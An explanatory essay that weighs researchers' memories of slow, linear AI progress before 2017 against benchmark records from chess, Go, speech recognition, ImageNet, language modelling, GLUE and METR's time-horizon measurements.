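# The pace of AI progress before and after 2017, in the records and in researchers' own accounts

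## The claim, the period and the terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. Researchers have worked on it under that name since the 1950s, and many who spent decades on it divide its history at about 2017. They remember progress before then as slow and roughly linear, with each year's systems beating the previous year's by about the same small margin. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, a new design for neural networks. Companies then used it to train ever larger models, which improved faster than anything the older researchers had seen.

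Researchers remember this history in more than one way. Raia Hadsell, who leads research at Google DeepMind and has worked in the field for twenty years, described "decades of steady progress and occasional setbacks" in the abstract of *Learning through AI's winters and springs*, her talk at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. She wrote that the field was "now" at an inflection point. AI products were already mainstream by then, so her turning point falls some years after 2017.

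John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), does name the Transformer, in a December 2022 comment under his own essay *The Plan 2022 Update*. In 2014 or 2015, a professor at his old college asked him about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Wentworth answered that it looked like every earlier wave of excitement. The algorithms would prove finicky, interest would die down, and about ten years after the start somebody would show that the method was equivalent to a known kind of statistical model, after which it would join the standard toolbox. In the comment, he called this prediction "basically correct up until transformers came along around 2017". He thought the pattern broke because the next big idea arrived after about five years instead of ten to fifteen, before enthusiasm for the last one had run out.

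Wentworth, who is not a veteran of the earlier decades, remembers progress coming in waves, whereas Hadsell remembers a steady climb. Wentworth adds that Transformer models took another two or three years to look impressive, so even someone who credits the 2017 design would date the visible change to 2019 or 2020.

### Training, benchmarks and compute

A neural network is a program made of many adjustable numbers, called weights. An early one was the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. According to the computing historian Thomas Haigh in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), its 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 weights, which drove eight outputs. In training, the network computes an answer for an example, and the training procedure compares that answer with the right one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made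 the error smaller, and goes on to the next example.

In a single-layer network, it is easy to see which weights caused a mistake. With more layers it is harder, because each input reaches the output along many paths. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed a practical solution, backpropagation, which starts from the error and uses calculus to work out, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to it. The method was powerful, but it needed far more data and computer time than most people had.

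A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words, given the words around them. The older kind, the n-gram model, works from counts of short word sequences. Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor who co-wrote a textbook on statistical language processing in 1999, explains it with a spelling mistake in his lecture *History of Natural Language Processing* (2026). Someone has typed "versatile acress whose" and could have meant "actress" or "across". "Actress" follows "versatile" with probability 0.0019, and "whose" follows "actress" with probability 0.0043. For "across", the two probabilities are 0.000092 and 0.000026. Multiplying each pair makes "actress" about 3,400 times more likely.

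Today's large language models also predict words, but with a neural network instead of the table of counts. *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning, 2022) explains that the system hides the next word, or one in the middle of a sentence, guesses it, and learns from its errors, billions of times over. Nobody has to label the text by hand. Because grammar, word meanings and facts about the world all help with the guessing, the model picks up some of each. Few people expected this. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM defined and named the modern language model in 1975, but Manning notes in the lecture that for decades researchers did not see it as a path to artificial intelligence. They looked instead to models of memory, planning and abstract reasoning.

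Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed tests for scoring and comparing different systems. For language, Manning traces the idea to Cyril Cleverdon, whose Cranfield tests of 1957 to 1967 combined a collection of documents with a set of queries and the correct answers. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so once a system reaches 95 per cent, later systems can gain at most five points, however good they are.

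Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Because compute has grown exponentially, they usually describe its growth by its doubling time, the time it takes to double.

### What "linear" can mean

A researcher who calls the old pace linear may be talking about test scores. If the best score on a benchmark rises by two points every year, the scores form a straight line on a chart, and anyone can check the claim against published results.

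The same word can also describe how far a field seems to have come. Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, asked for this kind of estimate in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). He guessed that in twenty years the areas he knew best had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way from their starting point to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few others at the same conference, all with twenty years in the field, roughly agreed. Hanson wanted people to judge each area as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because hindsight makes it easy to redefine a field by its successes. A chart can't settle such an estimate, because it depends on where the respondent thinks human ability lies and how he or she imagines the gap.

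For inputs such as compute, "steady" growth means growth by a constant factor, which is exponential. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every 6 months afterwards.

All of these can be true at once, as a small calculation shows. The table starts with one unit of compute and doubles it every 20 months, or three times in five years. For illustration, it assumes that each doubling adds two points to a test score.

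| Year | Compute (start = 1) | Doublings so far | Test score | Compute as a share of the year-20 amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 46 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 64 | 6 | 52 | 1.6% |
| 15 | 512 | 9 | 58 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 4,096 | 12 | 64 | 100% |

Over two decades, compute grows more than four-thousandfold while the score rises six points every five years. Someone who watched only the scores would correctly remember linear progress. If the doubling time then shortens to six months, compute doubles ten times in five years and the score rises twenty points instead of six, although the relation between compute and score has not changed. A sudden change of pace on a benchmark therefore need not come from a new idea.

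The last column bears on Hanson's question. In year 10, the project is halfway along if one counts doublings, but 1.6 per cent of the way if one counts compute. Hanson extended his estimate in a straight line and concluded that human-level ability was probably at least a century off. That extrapolation is safe only if the respondents' percentages keep rising at an even rate, which their answers do not guarantee.

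### From symbolic programs to ChatGPT

The founders of the leading AI laboratories preferred symbolic programs, which manipulate symbols according to rules of logic that people write by hand. They depended on a few government sponsors, who lost patience. American funding for machine translation dried up after a scientific panel, ALPAC, published a damning report in 1966. In Britain, the Lighthill report of 1973 was used to justify withdrawing funds from the country's most important AI laboratory. Popular histories call what followed the first "AI winter". Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023). Elite laboratories may have suffered, but the field as a whole grew, with membership of the main American special interest group for AI rising from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

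He has no such doubts about the next collapse. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders to the computer maker DEC into manufacturing configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, an expense few other firms could afford. The market failed at the end of the decade, and in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) Haigh calls the aftermath "a two-decade slump". By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in Google's collection of digitised books had fallen to less than a third of their peak.

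The name "artificial intelligence" was in decline for much of the period that veterans remember as one of steady gains. Those gains came largely from people who used other names for their work. In the 1970s Jelinek's speech group at IBM stopped writing linguistic rules and fitted hidden Markov models, which treat the spoken words as hidden states behind the recorded sound, to large amounts of text. Much of that text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for its antitrust defence. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. IBM applied the approach to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research.

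Deep learning made its first gains in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took neural networks to Microsoft and within months matched a system the company had worked on for over a decade. In 2012 George Dahl and colleagues reported that a neural network cut the word error rate, the share of words transcribed incorrectly, by about a third compared with the standard method, a result Manning shows in his lecture. The same year, Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest and beat programs that specialists had refined for years.

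Zhang (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that research on vision and language moved from hand-written rules to statistical models and then to networks that learn from raw data, using less human knowledge and more computing at each step. Language research adopted statistical models well before vision research did, but vision was the first to move to deep learning.

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all positions in a text to one another at once, whereas its leading predecessors processed text one step at a time, so it is well suited to training on many processors in parallel. In 2018 Google released BERT, a Transformer that learned by filling in missing words and that other researchers could adapt to a particular task with a little extra training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt many tasks from a written instruction or a few examples, with no extra training.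 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. As of December 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, often do software work that would take a skilled programmer a day.

### Whose memory, and which date

Hanson put his question to people with about twenty years in their field. That is a sensible threshold for a long-serving researcher, but the period that counts as "the old pace" depends on when the researcher reached it. Someone who reached twenty years in 2017 had started in 1997, after the expert-system collapse, and had spent most of their career among statistical methods. Someone who reaches twenty years in 2026 started in 2006, only six years before AlexNet.

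They also have several dates to choose from. The case for 2010 to 2012 rests on speech recognition, AlexNet and Epoch AI's estimate that the doubling time of training compute shortened in those years. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* dates the boom from AlexNet. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) similarly contrasts a long history of disappointment with the 2010s as a whole, when neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another. Another candidate is 2017, the year of the Transformer. Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, dates the upheaval in their field to that summer, though it acknowledges that neural networks had already changed the field.

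Manning makes a case for 2018 in his 2022 essay, writing that "everything changed" that year, when training on huge amounts of unlabelled text had its first major success. GPT-3 and Wentworth's remark about the delay before Transformers impressed anyone support 2020. ChatGPT supports 2022, when the public noticed.

Manning gives three of these dates. In the essay where he settles on 2018, he concedes that the previous era may, in hindsight, extend to 2017. In his 2026 lecture, he divides the neural period itself, with large language models beginning in 2022.

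## Performance records from 1957 to 2016

Test scores can show whether gains were as steady as researchers remember, but few fields have long records of them. In *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, the linguist Mark Liberman (2015) compared two conferences on language processing. None of the 34 presentations in 1983 used a published data set or a formal measure of success, while all 274 did in 2010. Comparable scores for language hardly go back beyond the late 1980s, so a longer series has to come from games, where the rules determine the score.

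### Chess

The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 242 points higher should score about 80 per cent. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings for programs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein got an IBM mainframe to play a full game, to 2019. They used results against human players up to 2006 and results from computer championships after that, because programs then outclassed people. The average gain was 37.6 points a year. This is a modest yearly gain, since a program that much stronger than its predecessor should score only about 55 per cent against it.

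The programs' computing power, measured in positions examined per second, grew by 38 per cent a year, and each tenfold increase was associated with 242 more Elo points. The base-10 logarithm of 1.38 is 0.14, so each year's growth was 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 34 points. Programs gained 37.6 points a year, so the growth in computing power nearly accounts for the gain.

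A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, then judges the positions it reaches. If each side always has ten moves to choose from, and each side's turn counts as one move, looking four moves ahead means judging 10,000 positions, and looking five ahead means judging 100,000. With b choices per turn and a depth of d moves, the number of positions is N = b^d, so d = log N / log b. Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of compute. If each extra move of depth adds about the same playing strength, multiplying compute by a given factor adds a roughly fixed amount to the rating, and steady exponential growth in compute makes ratings rise in a straight line.

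Only evidence from real programs can show whether each extra move of search depth adds the same playing strength, as that argument assumes, because nothing in the tree guarantees that a sixth move is worth as much as a fifth. Real programs also skip unpromising moves, which makes b smaller without changing the shape of the relation. Engineers' experience is consistent with the assumption. When IBM's team planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, they expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed.

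It is harder to say how much of the gain hardware caused, because two things that both rise for sixty years will correlate whether or not one drives the other. In the analysis by Thompson and colleagues, compute accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings, but algorithms improved over the same decades, and this kind of regression includes their effect in compute's share. The researchers themselves cite a calculation that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue reached it with far more hardware.

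The paper also reports a stricter check of whether increases in compute from one program to the next coincided with increases in rating. In this check, a tenfold increase in chess compute corresponds to a gain of only 93 points, with a standard error of 55, so hardware would explain about 13 of the 37.6 points gained a year. This is probably an undercount, because the check catches only immediate effects and programmers need time to exploit a new machine. As evidence that compute caused the gains, the paper relies instead on engineers' experiments in the fields it covers and on the fact that owners kept paying for bigger machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had long argued that hardware set the pace of AI. Chess fits that view better than most fields, but the 88 per cent figure is too high an estimate of what hardware contributed on its own.

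### Go

Go is a much bigger search problem than chess. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go. Go programs nevertheless improved faster, according to Thompson and colleagues, who converted the programs' amateur and professional ranks into Elo ratings and found an average gain of 84 points a year since the 1970s. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 points, almost exactly the same as in chess.

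The difference in pace between Go and chess matches a difference in how fast their compute grew. From 1990, when usable data begin, the compute behind Go programs roughly doubled every year. That is 0.29 of a tenfold step a year on a logarithmic scale, about twice the 0.14 for chess. At 246 points per tenfold step, it gives some 71 points a year. The Go estimate also holds up better under the stricter check, which still gives 209 points per tenfold step.

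Progress in Go was less steady, however, and compute explains only 49 per cent of the variation in ratings. In 2006 a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, lifted programs to the level of an advanced amateur on a small nine-by-nine board. The method judges a position by playing out many games from it, partly at random. In 2008 the team behind MoGo, which used this method, ran the program on supercomputers.

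Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with deep neural networks. In 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, the first time a program had defeated a professional without a handicap. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom many consider the best player of all time, by four games to one. Thompson and colleagues put its computing power at very roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's, and think the true multiple may be larger. AlphaGo's jump thus came partly from a new idea and partly from an unusually large amount of computing power. The average of 84 points a year doesn't show either leap, and both came before the Transformer.

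### Telephone speech

The best-known long series for language is Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls between strangers on an assigned topic. Systems transcribe the calls and are scored by word error rate, which also counts missing and added words. In Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), Liberman quotes a 1995 paper that put earlier error rates near 70 per cent and its own near 50 per cent. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives the IBM researchers' account of the later history. The last row of the table comes from Microsoft.

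| Year | Word error rate | System |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 50% | the one in the paper Liberman quotes |
| 1995 | 43% | a strong hidden Markov model system |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University |
| 2004 | 15.2% | IBM |
| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM |
| 2016 | 5.9% | Microsoft |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the scores for 2000, 2015 and 2016 come from the Switchboard part of a test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set in 2000, while the 2004 score comes from newer calls. The systems up to 2004 used hidden Markov models, with statistical mixtures that scored how well each short segment of audio matched each speech sound. The 2015 and 2016 systems used neural networks.

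### Did speech recognition stall in 2001?

*Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010), which readers debated on technology sites that May, declared speech recognition dead. Fortner wrote that accuracy on conversation had "flat-lined in 2001" at 80 per cent, against as much as 98 per cent for people, and that adding data or computing power no longer made any difference. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found no change when they checked again in 2006. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had moved its funding elsewhere, and NIST had last tested conversational speech in 2002. Fortner concluded that two decades of statistical methods had reached a dead end.

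People in the industry answered quickly. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that an accuracy figure means nothing without a defined task. Systems tuned to a narrow purpose, such as booking train tickets, scored above 90 per cent. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which sold the Dragon dictation software, made a similar point in a comment that kmaclean (2010) reposted on the VoxForge forum. Dictation by one known speaker into a close microphone was far more than 80 per cent accurate, and transcribing a conversation was a different task, which Dragon did not do. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* pointed to mobile phones, where short spoken searches were catching on. These are reasonable defences of the products, but none of them included a better score for conversation, which was Fortner's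 subject.

Better scores existed. *New Measures of Effectiveness for Human Language Technology* (Jones and colleagues, 2005), a paper from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reported an error rate of 15.2 per cent on conversational telephone speech, down 53 per cent in five years, which implies a starting rate of about 32 per cent. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reported the same 15.2 per cent for IBM's most accurate system on the 2004 test.

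Fortner's figure and this one date from about the same time. An accuracy of 80 per cent is an error rate of 20 per cent, and the best system in the 2003 evaluation had an error rate of 20.4 per cent. A year later, Chen and colleagues reached 16.1 per cent on the same recordings. In *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, a rival team, Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), report cutting their error rate from 17.5 to 13.5 per cent on a fixed set of calls, with a new system that was also more than 20 times faster.

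More data clearly helped. When the rival team added 1,930 hours of newly transcribed calls to its earlier 370 and also used the transcripts to improve its language model, its error rate on the 2003 test fell from 24.6 to 21.5 per cent before any other improvement. Testing continued after 2002, and NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists tests of telephone speech in 2003 and October 2004.

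After that the page lists only tests on meetings, so no official telephone score shows whether progress stalled or continued from 2005 to 2010. The IBM history calls 2004 the height of the older technology, which suggests that little happened afterwards. Liberman also remembered a stall, at 20 to 30 per cent, and placed it around 2000. A pause in the second half of the decade seems likely, but the flat line from 2001 starts at least three years too early.

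Fortner's view of usefulness was better supported. Jones and colleagues found that people read machine transcripts 37 per cent more slowly than clean ones. Readers of machine translations from Arabic answered 51 per cent of the questions on a comprehension test correctly, against 79 per cent for readers of human translations and a pass mark of 70. A system can halve its errors on a benchmark and still not be good enough for people to use.

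### Neural networks in speech

Neural networks had been used in speech recognition since the 1980s but had lost to older models. Dong Yu of Microsoft explained in Microsoft Research's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* that a better training method, called discriminative training, put the older models ahead on large vocabularies. His group's account of how neural networks later overtook them includes George Dahl's internship in June 2010, a month after Fortner's obituary for speech recognition.

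The new system kept the hidden Markov model but used a deep network to score the sounds. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, report that the error rate on a set of telephone calls fell by a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Both figures come from a single pass over the recording with no adjustment to the speaker's voice, so they are not directly comparable with IBM's 15.2 per cent of 2004, which took several rounds of adaptation. IBM's first pass had an error rate of 26.7 per cent. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the total reduction on Switchboard at over 40 per cent and called it arguably the largest gain from any single technology in the field.

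After that, the record error rate fell quickly. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports rates of 14 per cent "a few years ago", then 8.0, 6.6 and 5.8 per cent. The last figure slightly revises the 5.9 per cent that Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft announced in October 2016 in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, which surprised some people with decades in the field.

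Even this fast progress came in small steps. Xiong and his co-workers list what each change to their language model contributed. With an n-gram model, one of their systems had an error rate of 8.6 per cent. A first neural language model cut that to 7.6, and seven further changes brought it to 6.6. None of the seven lowered it by more than 0.3 points, and two made no visible difference. Combining several systems then gave the final 5.9. The main network designs dated from the 1980s and 1990s. A researcher on such a project could easily have seen the fastest years on record as more careful tuning.

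The claim of parity with people needs some care. Xiong and colleagues added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm, whose staff also had an error rate of 5.9 per cent. The human error rate of 4 per cent that researchers had quoted for years came from a "personal communication". On other calls, very careful transcribers had differed from one another by 4.1 to 4.5 per cent and quick ones by 9.6 per cent, so human performance depends heavily on how carefully people work. Microsoft's researchers added in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that conversational speech is often ambiguous. IBM's team found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training recordings. Neural networks are very good at memorising voices, so the scores overstate how well the systems would have handled new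 speakers.

### Liberman's rule

Liberman concluded from thirty years of shared benchmarks, which DARPA took up in the 1980s, that error rates generally fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. He wrote that most of the gain comes from many small improvements, and that a gain of one per cent is a reason to celebrate.

The rule can be written as e(t) = f + (e₀ − f)(1 − r)^t, where e₀ is the starting error, f is the floor, r is the fraction by which the gap between the error and the floor shrinks each year, and t is the number of years. With invented values of 40 per cent for the starting error, 4 per cent for the floor and 15 per cent for r, the error is 20.0 per cent after five years, 11.1 after ten, 7.1 after fifteen and 5.4 after twenty. It falls by 20 points in the first five years and by less than 2 in the last five.

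In progress of this kind, the remaining error shrinks exponentially because researchers remove about the same fraction of it each year. The yearly gain in accuracy points therefore keeps shrinking, whereas it would stay constant under linear improvement and grow under exponential improvement. The researchers involved may well remember the progress as steady, because every year's paper reports a similar percentage reduction in error. To someone outside the field watching the accuracy figure, progress appears to be slowing.

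Liberman offered this as the general experience of the field and did not fit it to data. The Switchboard results fit it only loosely. Ignoring the floor, the error rate fell by about 15 per cent a year from 43 per cent in 1995 to 19.3 per cent in 2000, though on different recordings. On the fixed 2000 test it then fell by about 6 per cent a year until May 2015, an average that covers both the likely pause and the first gains from deep learning. Over the next 17 months it fell by about 19 per cent a year. Assuming a floor of 4 per cent widens the gap between the two later periods, with rates of roughly 9 and 41 per cent a year. The percentage was therefore far from fixed, and it rose in the years before 2017, when under the rule the yearly gains in percentage points should have been shrinking.

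### ImageNet

Image recognition has a shorter record with a clearer change of pace. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph and made an error if none was right. The table shows the winning error rates among entries trained only on the contest's images. AlexNet's better-known 2012 rate of 15.3 per cent came from an entry that also trained on other images.

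| Year | Winning error rate | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the previous year's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 17% |

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 used image features that people had designed by hand. AlexNet, a deep network, won in 2012, and deep networks won every year afterwards. The table has only one yearly gain from before AlexNet, which is too little to show that vision had been advancing by two or three points a year for decades. The table does show errors falling by between 29 and 46 per cent in each of four successive years, all before the Transformer.

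Advances in image recognition also contributed to progress in speech recognition. Xiong and colleagues built their 2016 speech system partly on VGG and ResNet, two network designs that had first succeeded on ImageNet, so the late, rapid gains on Switchboard came partly from the same advances as those in vision.

The error rate fell the most in 2012, by 9.4 percentage points, but the largest proportional drop came in 2015, when nearly half of the remaining errors disappeared. By 2016 so few errors remained that the winner could improve by only 0.6 points. A vision researcher who followed only this contest would have seen progress slow down in the year before the Transformer.

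## Performance records since 2017

By 2017, error rates on ImageNet and Switchboard were so low that later results could show little change of pace. Language modelling is a better test because researchers scored new models on the same collection of text, the Penn Treebank, before and after the Transformer appeared.

### The Penn Treebank

The Penn Treebank test consists of about a million words from the Wall Street Journal. A model learns from most of the text, and researchers then check how well it predicts the words in a portion it has not seen. For each of those words, they take the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Their measure, perplexity, is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

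perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If the text had only two words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/100, the geometric mean would be 1/20 and the perplexity 20 (lower is better). A model that always gave equal probability to 20 words, one of them correct, would get the same score.

The table lists leading results. LSTMs are the step-by-step networks that led the field before the Transformer.

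| Date | Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | large LSTM | 78.4 |
| 2016 | large LSTM with better training | 75.0 |
| November 2016 | design that Google found by automated search | 62.4 |
| 2017 | standard LSTM, carefully tuned | 58.3 |
| August 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 |
| November 2017 | AWD-LSTM-MoS | 54.4 |
| October 2018 | Trellis Network | 54.2 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | 54.5 |

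The first two scores come from Takase's *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), which also lists a 2012 network at 124.7. Most of the later scores appear in two collections of published results, OpenCodePapers and NLP-progress' *Language modeling*. Their figures sometimes differ. For example, NLP-progress lists 55.97 for the November 2017 model.

The Transformer made no visible difference on this test. Perplexity fell by nearly a quarter between the 2016 LSTM and August 2017, then hardly moved for over a year. Transformer-XL, the one Transformer in the table, did no better than an LSTM from fourteen months earlier. People who doubt that the Transformer changed the pace have pointed to this test as showing roughly smooth gains from 2014 through 2018, but the gains were less smooth than they suggest.

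The fast period owed much to careful tuning. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) searched automatically for the best training settings for several designs. They found that the standard LSTM beat more recent ones once it had proper regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a network from memorising its training text. The AWD-LSTM of August 2017 reached 52.8, better than Transformer-XL's score in 2019, with a method that raises the probability of words that have just occurred in the test text. Takase leaves such scores out because they draw on the test data.

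Under the usual rules, models could learn only from the Penn Treebank's million words, which is very little text for a neural network. The models in the later rows had more than 20 million weights each. The leaderboard *Language Modelling on Penn Treebank (Word Level)* marks its best entry as having used extra data. That entry, a model built on BERT, which had already learned from a large body of other text, scored 36.1 in April 2019. The best LSTM without extra data scored 44.8 that September. Both scores are for the validation portion, which researchers use for tuning, so they do not belong in the table. The Penn Treebank records show no bend in 2017 partly because the rules excluded the vast amounts of text on which Transformers later did so well.

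*Algorithmic progress in language models* pools more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two text collections, the Penn Treebank and WikiText. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. This estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large change of pace in any single year.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In April 2018, ten months after the Transformer paper, researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE, a set of nine language tests. The tests include deciding whether one sentence follows from another and judging whether a film review is favourable. A system's GLUE score is its average over the nine tests, which the designers wanted to reward a general grasp of language over skill at a single task.

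OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 on the GLUE language-understanding benchmark in June 2018, and BERT scored 80.5 that October. By June 2019, fourteen months after GLUE's release, the best system had reached 88.4, above the 87.1 that human volunteers averaged after a short training session.

GLUE's designers had already started on a replacement, SuperGLUE, which they published in May 2019. They picked its eight tests partly because BERT did badly on them. Their best system, built on BERT, scored 71.5 against a human baseline of 89.8. Google's T5 model reached 88.9 that October, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021.

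Language researchers understandably found this sudden. Speech recognition took more than twenty years to match professional transcribers' error rate on Switchboard, while language programs went from well below the human baseline to above it in fourteen months on GLUE and twenty on SuperGLUE. But nobody had a GLUE score for 2010 or 2015, so the comparison sets the whole Switchboard series against only the steepest part of the progress on language tests. The human baselines also came from people paid to do an unfamiliar task, and a program can beat them without understanding language as well as they do.

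Fast gains on language tests began before BERT. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites reading comprehension scores that began rising quickly after 2016. By 2018 programs had beaten people on one such test but were still useless for most tasks.

### METR's time horizon

Once tests stay useful for only a year or two, no single test can track a long-term trend. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, addressed this by scoring every task on a common scale, the time a skilled person needs to do it. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They combined two existing sets of tasks with 66 new short ones, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and paid specialists to attempt them. A task's difficulty is the geometric mean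 of the times taken by those who succeeded.

The researchers then give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve for its chance of success. In simplified form the curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the time the task takes a human, k sets how steeply success falls as t grows, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. With k = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the eight-hour tasks.

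The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work on its own, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

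The record starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The other figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
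| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days for models from 2023 on. The table shows the same speedup, with about four doublings in the roughly three years from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 and more than ten in the next four years. The slower early rate is less certain because it depends on a handful of models and on tasks that take a person a few seconds. If progress did speed up, it did so years after the Transformer was introduced.

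The most recent estimates are uncertain for a different reason. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and by early 2026 it had few tasks left that the newest models failed. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is twelve hours, with an interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the twelve-hour figure literally either in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and added that the human completion times for many of the longest tasks were guessed instead of measured. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

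METR's newest work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

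People disagree about how much the hours mean outside the test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of its own peers. METR concedes much of the first point. A program must be able to score every task, which rules out most work that depends on taste or on dealing with other people. The testers also started each task without prior context, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours.

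Data from the AI companies support the critics' view that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That is a horizon of a few hours at best, whereas METR's chart had reached twelve hours eight months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a gap of more than thirtyfold between projections from benchmarks and the companies' own data for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The companies' figures are no cleaner as a measure of pace, since researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, but they too show improvement, with OpenAI's 46 per cent up from 23 per cent in March.

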